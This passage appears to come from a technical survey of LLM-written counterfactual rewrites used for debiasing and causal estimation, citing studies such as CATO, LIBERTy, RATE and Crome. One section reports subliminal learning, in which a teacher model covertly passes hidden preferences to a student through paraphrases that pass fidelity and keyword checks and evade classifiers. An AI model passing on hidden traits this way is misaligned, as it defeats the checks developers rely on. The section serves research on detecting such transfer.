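Feder, Wald and colleagues point out that an analyst can test the distribution of rewrites, although nobody can check a single rewrite against X(b). For patients with the same M, the analyst can compare notes rewritten in b's style with notes that b wrote. A statistical test for a difference between the two samples would catch the surplus of blood-pressure readings, for example.

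Passing the test doesn't show that any one rewrite is correct. Suppose 100 patients have the same M and 50 of them are in pain, which M doesn't record but b mentions whenever a patient has it. A rewriter that mentions pain in a random half of the notes will produce the right distribution but be wrong about roughly 50 patients. It would do equally well on the test if it gave each of these patients another's note.

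Whether each rewrite must match the true counterfactual for its own text depends on the use. Training a classifier requires only the right distribution of texts within each label, so swapping notes between patients with the same diagnosis does no harm. If a rewriter reversed the opinion in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, however, the collection as a whole might look unchanged, but all 200 reviews would have the wrong label. Explaining why a model made a particular prediction about one patient requires that patient's own counterfactual.

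CATO's difference-in-differences version estimates individual counterfactuals, but it requires the stronger assumption that the change from the progress note to the discharge summary is the same for all patients with the same M and final caregiver. This assumption fails if two such patients recover at different speeds.

Knowing everything about the process that produced a text may not be enough to determine its counterfactual either. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a language model that answers "Blue" when asked for its favourite colour, and considers what it might have answered to a different prompt. If the model is deterministic, the counterfactual answer is its output for the other prompt. If it picks words at random, the answer depends on how one defines the counterfactual. The paper argues against an earlier method whose definition favours outputs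 close to the original one.

### Putting the causal graph in the prompt

A rewriter can hold the right things constant only if it knows what they are. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, put this information in the prompt. Their aim is to explain a classifier by measuring how its prediction moves when one concept in the text changes. They start from a causal graph drawn by an expert and sort the other concepts by their role:

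- The rewriter must hold confounders fixed.
- It must let mediators, which lie on a causal path from the changed concept, respond to the change. For the direct effect alone, it holds them fixed too.
- It must not hold fixed any collider, a variable that both the changed concept and the outcome influence.

In an example from Gat and colleagues, a patient writes to a doctor about a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, which they call a confounder. Strictly, the common cause is the disease, but holding the loss of taste fixed blocks the path through it. The sore throat is a mediator because coughing can irritate the throat.

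To measure the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and keep the other two symptoms, and GPT-4 changed only the description of the cough. For the total effect, they told it to keep the loss of taste and added that a cough could affect the throat. One of the two messages it wrote described only a slight soreness, and the other hardly changed the description of the throat.

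Both messages may be reasonable, since not every sore throat comes from coughing, but each should occur at the right rate. The prompt specifies the arrows in the graph but not their strength, which GPT-4 has to supply from what it learned in training. Suppose 30% of such patients would still have a sore throat with only a mild cough, but GPT-4 keeps the sore throat in 60% of its rewrites. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting might help. Here, rewrites with a sore throat would get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the others 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. But this requires knowing the 30% figure, and the result would be right only on average, not for this patient.

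They also prove that approximate counterfactuals rank the effects of different concepts correctly, on average, whatever the causal graph. The proof defines an approximate counterfactual as one for which the classifier's prediction is off by a random error with a mean of zero. A language model's rewrites may not meet this definition. If the rewriter makes every text more polished and the classifier responds to polish, the errors all shift the prediction in the same direction, and averaging over many rewrites won't remove them.

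Their own results suggest that this happens. They used CEBaB, the restaurant review dataset from the CATO experiments, which also contains human edits that each change one aspect of a review, such as the service. The error is the distance between a method's estimated effect and the effect of the human edit, averaged over five classifiers. It was 0.30 with one ChatGPT rewrite per review and 0.28 with ten. Independent errors with a mean of zero would have shrunk to about a third. Most of the error must therefore be common to all ten rewrites or come from the human edits, each of which is only one possible version.

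### A test with known counterfactuals

On CEBaB, ChatGPT's rewrites were much better than matching, which looks for a similar existing review that differs in the relevant aspect. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for picking a review at random. A small model trained on human edits had the lowest error, 0.28, which fits the suspicion that the benchmark gives better scores for resembling human editing.

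Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a test where the counterfactuals follow from a known process. They wrote a causal model for each of three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts on a health forum and job applicants' personal statements. Each model draws values for concepts such as age, education and symptoms, with random noise. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text of 300 to 350 words, using a given persona and template and always choosing its most likely words. To produce a counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, change one concept, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. These are Pearl's three steps, except that the noise, persona and template are already stored and don't have to be inferred.

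The ranking was reversed here, as rewriting with a causal prompt like Gat and colleagues' had an error of 0.55, while the five matching methods had errors of 0.34 to 0.51. The rewrites also put the effects of two changes in the right order only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person edits a short text, which is a different task from reproducing what the underlying process would have generated.

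The test favours matching in some ways. The texts available for matching come from the same artificial process as the counterfactuals, and the best matching method relies on a network trained to predict the label. Changing one value in GPT-4o's instructions can also alter wording elsewhere that a careful editor would leave alone, and the benchmark treats those changes as part of the true counterfactual. Matching might therefore not win on texts written by people, but the result does show that agreement with human edits is weak evidence that a rewrite is the true counterfactual.

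### When the editor is perfect

Even perfect rewrites leave a problem in correcting a model that has already learned a bias. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) proposed a correction that needs no retraining. An editor produces a version of each test text for every value of B, the biased model classifies all the versions, and a weighted average of its predictions replaces its original prediction.

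Let x_b be the version with B=b, and let p(x_b) be the model's probability that it has label 1. The corrected prediction is

Σ_b w_b · p(x_b)

where the weights add up to 1. The target is h*(x) = P(Y=1 | x*), the best prediction from the B-free content x* alone. Matton and colleagues assume an anti-causal task, a perfect editor and a model that has learned the true probabilities in its training data, so that p(x_b) = P(Y=1 | x*, b). The best weights are then w_b = P(B=b | x*), again in the training data, because the law of total probability gives

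Σ_b P(b | x*) · P(Y=1 | x*, b) = P(Y=1 | x*)

The difficulty is that a user with only the trained model and some unlabelled texts generally can't work out these weights. To see why, write the odds of label 1 using Bayes' rule:

P(Y=1 | x*, b) / P(Y=0 | x*, b) = [P(Y=1) · P(x*, b | Y=1)] / [P(Y=0) · P(x*, b | Y=0)]

In an anti-causal task, x* and B are independent once the label is known, so P(x*, b | y) = P(x* | y) · P(b | y). The factors without b combine into the odds from the content alone, h*/(1 − h*). Taking logarithms gives

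log-odds of p(x_b) = log-odds of h*(x) + λ(b), with λ(b) = log [P(b | Y=1) / P(b | Y=0)]

The model's prediction thus splits into a content term and a bias term, and the bias term depends only on B. In the collection of 1,000 film reviews, 20% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones contain a negation. So λ is log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.10 with a negation and log(0.8/0.4) ≈ +0.69 without one. The table shows this calculation for two reviews.

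| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" from content alone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model's prediction with a negation | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Model's prediction without a negation | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Best weight for the version with a negation | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Average with the best weights | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A user sees only the two predictions, such as 0.57 and 0.89. Their difference in log-odds gives the gap between the two values of λ (1.79), but not the values themselves. Suppose that 40% of the positive training reviews and 80% of the negative ones had contained a negation. The values of λ would then be −0.69 and +1.10, which are just as far apart, and a review whose content makes it 73% likely to be positive would receive the same two predictions. The best weight for the version with a negation would be 0.51 instead of 0.28.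 Unlabelled reviews don't distinguish the two cases, because both fit them equally well if the share of positive reviews is lower in the second.

Retraining on two versions of every review, one with a negation and one without, avoids this difficulty. Negations are then equally common in both classes, so λ(b) is zero for both values of b.

The split also shows what happens without positivity. Researchers filtered the restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning the ambiance is positive and every other review is negative, which makes λ plus or minus infinity. A model that had learned those probabilities would give 1 to the version that mentions the ambiance and 0 to the other, whatever else the review contained. Averaging the two with equal weights would give every review 0.5.

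### Estimating the weights

The simplest solution is to use the same weights for every text. Each p(x_b) rises with h*(x), so an average with fixed weights does too, and ranking the texts by that average puts them in the best possible order. The probabilities can still be wrong, like the 0.73 for review A.

Matton and colleagues also try to recover the best weights from the language model itself, which can assign a probability to any text. They weight each version by that probability, divided by the total for all versions. This gives the best weights under two further assumptions:

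1. The model's probability for a text equals the probability of that text in its training data.
2. Apart from content and B, the versions are equally probable. That is, P(X=x_b | x*, b) is the same for every b.

Since P(X=x_b) = P(X=x_b | x*, b) · P(x*, b), the second assumption makes the first factor cancel when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves P(b | x*). But editing easily breaks this assumption. For example, replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget" adds a word, and longer texts are usually less probable. If the version of review A with a negation were ten times less probable because of its length alone, its weight would fall from 0.28 to about 0.04, and the corrected prediction would be 0.88 instead of 0.80.

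Three tests on unlabelled texts look for such problems. If any of them fails, the method falls back on equal weights.

| Test | Reason for it | Use equal weights if |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the bias | With a weak bias, all weights give similar predictions | Changing B shifts the log-odds by less than 0.5 on average |
| Collapsed weights | The editor or the model may favour one value of B in nearly every text | One version's median weight is above 0.8 |
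| Agreement | Texts that look more like label 1 should give more weight to the value of B that goes with label 1 | The rank correlation between the two is below 0.5 |

Matton and colleagues fixed these thresholds before running the tests. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, because weights can be wrong without collapsing and still correlate with the content.

### Results on six models

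They tried the method on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and B was a closing sentence in which the user called the solution correct or incorrect, or was unsure. In the other, they decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and B was the person's gender. In the training data for the first task, the user called 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones "incorrect". For the second, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. The test data reversed these links.

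The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random example with label 1 above one with label 0, averaged over the six models. Guessing gives 0.5. Some models learned to predict the whole text as well as the label, and others only the label.

| Method | Maths, whole text | Biographies, whole text | Maths, label only | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
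| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Weights from the model | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Weights chosen by the tests | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Averaging repaired most of the damage. The model's own weights did better than equal weights after training on the whole text and worse after training on the label only. This is expected, because learning only to predict labels doesn't train a model to reproduce the probabilities of the training texts. The tests selected equal weights in every label-only case, without any information about how the models had been trained. The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned, which already tended to agree with the user's opinion. Their score on the maths task rose from 0.113 to 0.609.

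The editor in the maths task is nearly perfect, because a simple rule replaces one sentence and changes nothing else. Equal weights should therefore produce the best possible ranking, but after label-only training they scored 0.676, compared with 0.791 for retraining on balanced data. The edits can't explain this gap, so the models must not have learned the true probabilities. They probably learned less about checking solutions because the user's opinion usually indicated the answer.

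A good ranking also didn't ensure good decisions. When the three versions were weighted equally, only 52% of the maths verdicts were right. The sentence expressing the user's uncertainty sounds neutral, but in the training data it accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones. Its λ is therefore +2.94, the same as for the opinion "correct", so two of the three versions push the model towards "correct". If the content of a solution makes it only 20% likely to be correct, the three predictions are 0.83, 0.83 and 0.01, which average 0.56.

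The correction lowers scores when the bias still holds. On maths data with the same link as in training, the uncorrected models trained on the whole text scored 0.961, compared with 0.725 after correction.

The biographies are a harder test of editing, because Claude Opus had to change names, pronouns and other signs of gender throughout the text. But Matton and colleagues had too few biographies of male paralegals and female attorneys for the reversed test, so they made more with the same editing procedure. At least 456 of the 582 test biographies had already been edited before the correction edited them again. The high scores are therefore only weak evidence about biographies that no model has edited.

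## What else does the rewriting model change?

A small flaw in a rewritten text, such as slightly tidier punctuation, hardly matters on its own. But if it appears more often with one label than with another, the rewriter has replaced one biased feature with another, which can do harm across the dataset.

### A trace that predicts the label

For example, in the collection of 1,000 film reviews, negations carried about 0.125 bits of information about the label until 200 rewrites balanced them. Suppose every rewritten review has a trace, something in its wording or formatting that a model can detect without error. Let T=1 for the rewritten reviews and T=0 for the others.

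If all 200 rewritten reviews are positive, the trace guarantees a positive label. Of the other 800 reviews, 300 are positive, which leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty about each label. The average uncertainty is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.954 ≈ 0.76 bits, so the trace alone carries about 0.24 bits of information about the label, almost twice as much as the rewriting removed.

If 100 rewrites come from each class, the trace alone carries no information about the class. But every rewritten review with a negation is now positive and every one without a negation is negative, so the trace and the negation together still carry about 0.24 bits.

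The reason is that each rewrite reverses B. A model that can see both T and the new B can work out the original value, B₀, and

IG(Y, (B,T)) = IG(Y, B₀) + IG(Y, T | B₀)

The last term is never negative, so if every rewrite reverses B, the total can't fall below the original 0.125 bits, whichever reviews the rewriter edits.

| What the rewriter does | Bits from the trace alone | Bits from trace and negation | Untouched reviews with a negation: share positive | Untouched reviews without one: share positive |
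|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.125 | 25% | 67% |
| Adds a negation to 200 positive reviews | 0.24 | 0.28 | 25% | 50% |
| Reverses the negation in 100 reviews of each class | 0 | 0.24 | 33% | 60% |
| Adds an opposite version of every review | 0 | 0.125 | 25% | 67% |
| Rewrites 400 reviews, half of them without changing the negation | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Rewrites every review, with negation assigned by chance | 0 | 0 | none left | none left |

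The last two columns matter because new reviews that people write have no trace. A model that has learned to use the trace will treat them like the untouched training reviews. If the training set contains every original and its opposite version, such a model will be as biased on new reviews as one trained only on the originals.

Passing every review through the rewriter solves this, provided that negations are assigned at random. All the training reviews then have the trace, but it must not vary with the label, the new negation or the original one. A review that already has the assigned value needs only a paraphrase, while the others need a real edit. If a model can distinguish the two, it can again recover B₀, so the prompt should require equally thorough rewriting in both cases. New reviews will also differ in style from everything in the training set.

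The fifth row requires less rewriting. The rewriter takes 200 negative reviews with a negation and 200 positive ones without. It removes the negation from a random half of the negative reviews, adds one to a random half of the positive reviews, and only paraphrases the other 200. Negation is then unrelated to the label both among the 400 rewritten reviews and among the 600 untouched ones.

Real traces are harder to detect. If all 200 rewrites are positive and a model correctly identifies rewritten and untouched reviews 90% of the time, the trace carries about 0.10 bits of information about the label. If the model is right 77% of the time, the rate at which BERT recognised crowd workers' revisions, the trace carries about 0.04 bits.

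### How recognisable is model-written text?

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer. After training on 10,000 answers from each chatbot, it was right about 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. With the words in random order it still scored 88.9%, so most of the detectable difference is in word choice. A classifier based on BERT reached 91.1%, so even small models can detect these differences.

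They also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase all the answers. A classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the original chatbot 91.4% of the time, so passing all texts through one rewriter does not erase the differences between them. If a dataset already contains model-written reviews, mostly in one class, another round of rewriting probably won't hide them. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites other studies in which models could be identified by their style after paraphrasing or translation.

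These were mostly free answers to questions, where the model chose its own content and layout. An edit that changes three words leaves much less to recognise, so 97.1% overstates how visible a careful rewrite would be. Different outputs of the same model are also hard to tell apart. When Sun, Yin and colleagues changed only the settings for how a model randomly picks words, classifiers distinguished pairs of settings 50–60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

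A model trained on generated text can inherit that text's style. When one copy of Qwen 2.5-7B was fine-tuned on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, a classifier could tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time. The inherited style matters more when the trained model writes answers than when it only assigns a label.

### Preferences that pass through paraphrases

A rewriter may also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even when that output is only a list of numbers. Balancing the rewrites across classes does not prevent this, because the effect does not depend on any link with the label.

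In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested a case close to debiasing. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model kept only the paraphrases it judged almost perfectly faithful, and a keyword filter removed references to dolphins. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

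This student named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 2–4 points for three other animals, though one of those three increases was not statistically significant. Paraphrases of insults to dolphins had almost the same effect (18.1 points) as paraphrases of the neutral sentences. A different model rechecked the accepted paraphrases of unrelated sentences for fidelity and rejected only about 2% of them. Checking that paraphrases preserve meaning therefore can't rule out this kind of transfer.

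Other experiments show that the effect is real but uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced it with number sequences. In Qwen 2.5-7B, one politician's share of the answers rose from 0.06% to 78%, but the model chose some animals less often after training that should have promoted them. Gemma 3-4B showed a weaker effect and Ministral 8B almost none. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50, so failing to detect a trace does not prove that the data is harmless.

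The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After training with Qwen's standard opening instruction, a student model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when that instruction was present and in only about 13% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. It is unclear how these results apply to GPT-4.1 nano, because OpenAI does not publish details of its fine-tuning procedure.

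Transfer is also most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although it can occur between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Many debiasing projects use a GPT model to rewrite data for a model from another family, and none of them instruct the rewriter to love a particular animal. The risk would be higher if a developer fine-tuned a model on biased data and then used it to rewrite the training set for a fresh copy of the original model.

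The transfer can also happen through outputs other than prose. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a biased teacher supplied only numerical labels for an unrelated task, but the student picked up part of the teacher's preference. The student's wording also moved closer to the teacher's. It was closer than a control student's in 168 examples, and the control's was closer in 71.

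### Errors in the label and the content

A rewriter can also simply get the edit wrong. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its prediction. One dataset was a multilingual version of MNLI, and the other contained sentences on seven topics. They found four kinds of error:

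- Copying: the model returned the text unchanged in 6.7% of the topic sentences and 2.1% of the inference pairs.
- Negation: it added a word such as "not", which often failed to produce the intended label.
- Inconsistency: the edited text contradicted itself, for example by stating that an event took place and that it was forbidden.
- Wrong language: the model answered in English, say, when the text should have been in Swahili.

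The errors with negation are a particular problem for debiasing, because a rewriter that must change the label can bring back the link between negation and contradiction.

On the topic sentences, the edits usually changed the classifier's prediction but often left the true topic unchanged, so the augmented training set contained wrong labels. Training on it reliably improved results only in English and Spanish, and it lowered accuracy in Swahili by 2 to 8 points. In a small test on the inference data, removing copied texts and texts in the wrong language raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points in English, Arabic, German and Spanish. The paper also reports gains of more than 2 points in Hindi and Swahili, but these are doubtful because the starting figures for those two languages match its results for the topic data.

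When an edit should keep the label, the main danger is losing the content that justifies the label. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in hospital notes in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*. They compared a plain request to rephrase a note with a request, modelled on CATO, to change only the physician's writing style. In an invented example, the style-only version changed "fever" to "high fever" and "cough" to "persistent cough".

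Their own method first has a small medical language model list the terms that must survive, then includes the list in the rewriter's prompt. Let r be the share of critical terms on the list, ε the chance that the rewriter alters a listed term, and p the chance that it alters an unlisted one. The expected share of altered terms is at most

r·ε + (1 − r)·p

If p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.18 instead of 0.5. The table compares the methods on 300 notes. It gives added items as a percentage of the number of items in the original notes.

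| Rewriting method | Terms lost | Terms added | Concepts lost | Concepts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rephrasing | 49% | 59% | 44% | 29% |
| Style-only prompt | 53% | 62% | 28% | 38% |
| With a list of protected terms | 21% | 33% | 27% | 26% |

Counting terms exaggerates the damage, because a correct synonym counts as one loss and one addition. The concept figures treat synonyms as the same. By that measure, the list preserves hardly more than the style-only prompt, though it leads to fewer invented concepts. The rewriter was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so a leading model would probably do better. The result is also weak evidence about CATO's main clinical experiments, which altered vectors instead of writing new notes.

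The errors didn't always harm the final model. When Cho and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, accuracy was 72.1% without augmentation, 73.6% with plain rephrasing and 75.7% with rephrasing that protected terms. With a Qwen model, plain rephrasing lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 52.0%, while protecting terms raised it to 59.9%. Preserving the medical content seems to help, but the number of lost terms does not predict how well a model will learn from the notes.

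### When one model does every job

Checks catch fewer of these errors if the same language model describes the bias, rewrites the texts and judges the results. Suppose the model doesn't treat "hardly" as a negation. It will leave "hardly" out of its description of the bias, use the word freely when asked to remove negations, and then approve rewrites that contain it.

Published work contains milder forms of this circularity. Wang and colleagues used the same model to write and label each edited text. In one comparison, Cho and colleagues scored the notes with the same program that had chosen the protected terms. When they repeated the comparison with a different scoring program, their method still preserved more terms, 76% against 43% for plain rephrasing.

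Separate checks like Ravuru and Srivastava's reduce the problem, but a check of meaning alone would still have missed the influence of the teacher model that preferred dolphins. A teacher may even pass on a preference just by selecting texts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a variant in which the teacher only scores existing examples, so the model that chooses which rewrites to keep can matter as well as the one that writes them.

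### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to cancel some of the rewriter's off-target changes. The paper studies reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to give answers that people prefer. It estimates how much a property B of an answer, such as length, affects the score R.

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Comparing each answer with a rewritten version is better, but the rewriter may change more than the length. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. Rewriting then changes both the length and the typos, and the typos affect the score, so rewriting is a confounder in the strict sense in this comparison.

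The solution is to leave the original out of the comparison. Let Re(x, b) be the text that the rewriter produces from x when asked for B=b. If the original has B=1, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − R(Re(x, 0))

and if it has B=0, the estimate is

R(Re(x, 1)) − R(Re(Re(x, 1), 0))

Both texts in each comparison have been rewritten, so both have had their typos corrected. Averaging the first expression gives the effect for texts that had the property, and averaging the second gives the effect for those that did not. Weighting the two averages by the size of each group gives the overall effect.

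In one example, a film review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". B=1 means that the review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The original scored −7.6, while the first rewrite, which begins "Great to see some", and the second, which begins "It was great", both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points (−7.6 + 5.6), but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect (−5.6 + 5.6).

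To prove that the method works on average, Reber and colleagues divide a text into B, a part Z that the rewriter never alters (perhaps the topic), and a part ξ that it may alter (perhaps the typos). They make two assumptions:

1. The rewriter draws the new ξ from the same distribution whether it is adding B or removing it.
2. The score is a sum, R = R₁(B, Z) + R₂(ξ), so B and Z don't change how much the typos matter.

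For a text with B=1, the expected difference between the second rewrite and the first is then

R₁(1, Z) + E[R₂(ξ)] − R₁(0, Z) − E[R₂(ξ)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z)

which is the true effect. With bounded scores and independently sampled texts, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of texts. If only the second assumption fails, the method still measures an effect, but it is the effect of B in texts with the rewriter's polish, which may not be the effect in the originals.

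The first assumption is doubtful for some properties. A rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and leave something out to shorten it, and these changes may not be exact opposites. Rewriting can also fail because the property doesn't fit the text. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, GPT-4o produced a question about folding them so that they're "annoyingly the same size".

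### Typos and length

Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, both the simple comparison and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and used reviews selected so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. Length should barely affect the classifier's output. The simple comparison gave a strong effect, which grew with the correlation. The estimate from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from a double rewrite remained stable. The difference between one and two rewrites therefore depends on the property and the data.

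Reber and colleagues then measured several leading reward models of the time. The simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Researchers had often described reward models as biased towards long answers, and the company NCSOFT had built a model to correct several such biases in an earlier one. Measured by the double rewrite, the new model improved less on length than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from the way people measured it.

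This conclusion depends on what "longer" means. The double rewrite measures the effect of the length GPT-4o adds when told to change nothing else, which may be mostly padding. People's longer answers often contain more information, and a reward model could score those higher without rewarding padding. The result is good evidence that length alone raises reward less than the raw correlation suggests, but other ways of lengthening an answer could have different effects.

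### Causal edits and tied pairs

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method that uses rewriting to train reward models instead of measuring them. Because nobody can list all the biased features a reward model might use, they ask a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and relevance, and edit those.

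The training data contains three kinds of pairs:

- Original pairs, where people preferred one answer to the other.
- Causal pairs, where Gemini has made one quality of an answer better or worse, and the reward model must prefer the better version.
- Tied pairs, which attach two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant and they should get equal scores.

If an edit makes an answer longer as well as clearer, training on the causal pair rewards both length and clarity. The same two answers can appear again as a tied pair, in which the longer one gets no extra reward. Tied pairs can also counteract the effect of traces left by rewriting, because they often pair an edited answer with its original.

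Let Δ be the difference between the scores of the two answers, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) be the model's probability that the first is better. For original and causal pairs, with the better answer first, the training loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as Δ grows. For tied pairs it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This term is smallest at Δ = 0, where the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being better. The paper's combined formula puts the wrong sign before it, which would reward large differences. Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

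The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. All three models start from Gemma 2-9B and compare answers in pairs. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce reliance on spurious features.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
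| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

reWordBench applies 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the others on 21 of them and improved overall accuracy by up to 9.1 points. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the starting point, however, its average was only 1.1 points above RRM's, and it did 3.1 points worse on hard chat.

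Some of the gains may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from removing biases. Gemini's rewriting is meant to make one answer in each causal pair more accurate or relevant than the other, and the reward model can learn from that difference directly. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weaker Gemma 3-27B as the rewriter, and Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. But Gemma is also much larger than the reward model it helped to train, so the result makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

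Their comparison of tied pairs is more informative. Adding any kind of tied pair they tried gave better results than using causal pairs alone. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which Gemini had rewritten the worse answer to match the content of the better one. They also tried tying each answer to its own paraphrase, but point out that paraphrasing may accidentally change the answer's quality, making the tie label wrong. Using an unrelated question avoids this risk because it requires no new rewriting.

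The paper's theoretical result is that the number of spurious features has only a weak, logarithmic effect on the error. This assumes that the counterfactuals are perfect and that spurious features do not change in response to quality. An edit that makes an answer both clearer and longer violates the second assumption, which is one reason the tied pairs are needed.

### Measuring an effect and making training data

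The double rewrite is useful for measurement because its errors cancel in an average of differences, but each rewritten text keeps its flaws. A classifier trained on those texts can still learn something false from an invented symptom in one note, even if the average is correct.

Training on once- and twice-rewritten reviews instead of the originals would at least give every review the rewriter's style. But the first rewrite always flips the original value of B, and the second restores it. If a model could tell how many times a review had been rewritten, it could recover B₀ and with it the original 0.125 bits. Outputs that one model generates under different sampling settings are hard to tell apart, which suggests that this clue would be weak, but counting rewrites is a different task.

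Guo and colleagues offer another measurement tool for cases where the outcome of the rewritten text is unknown, such as how readers would have reacted to an angrier post. They train a network to predict the outcome from the original posts while also representing originals and rewrites so similarly that a second classifier can't tell them apart. In tests on three partly artificial datasets, this gave more accurate effect estimates than the same network without the extra training. However, if every rewrite is angrier than its original, anger also distinguishes the two groups, so weighting similarity too heavily could remove the property whose effect they want to measure.

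Training data is safer when the traces left by rewriting can't predict the label. A classifier of reviews can learn from a mixture of real edits and plain paraphrases, as in the fifth row of the first table. A reward model can learn from tied pairs, but these have no direct equivalent for a classifier that must label every text. Protecting a list of terms helps with both measurement and training, as long as the list doesn't include the feature the rewriter has to change. None of these measures prevents subliminal learning. The best available precaution against it is to use a rewriter from a different model family than the model being trained.

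## Which NLP methods correct for bias without changing the data?

Rewriting texts with a model can leave traces of the rewriter, add symptoms that weren't in the original or pass on the rewriter's preferences. Other methods avoid these risks by leaving the texts unchanged and correcting the model during training, at prediction time, in the prompt or in reinforcement learning. Most of them use a formula from causal inference, which gives a causal effect only if the causal graph is correct and the method computes the terms in the formula. Most of these methods do not fully meet at least one of these conditions.

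### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

The simplest correction applies the back-door formula to a classifier's predictions. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, trained classifiers to tell whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles. They sampled the users so that gender, the confounder U, correlated with the city. Their prediction for a text x is

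Σ_u P(y | x, u) · P(u)

During training, the classifier receives each user's gender as an extra input. At prediction time the gender is unknown, so the classifier makes one prediction as if the user were a man and another as if the user were a woman, then averages the two, weighting each by that gender's share of the training data.

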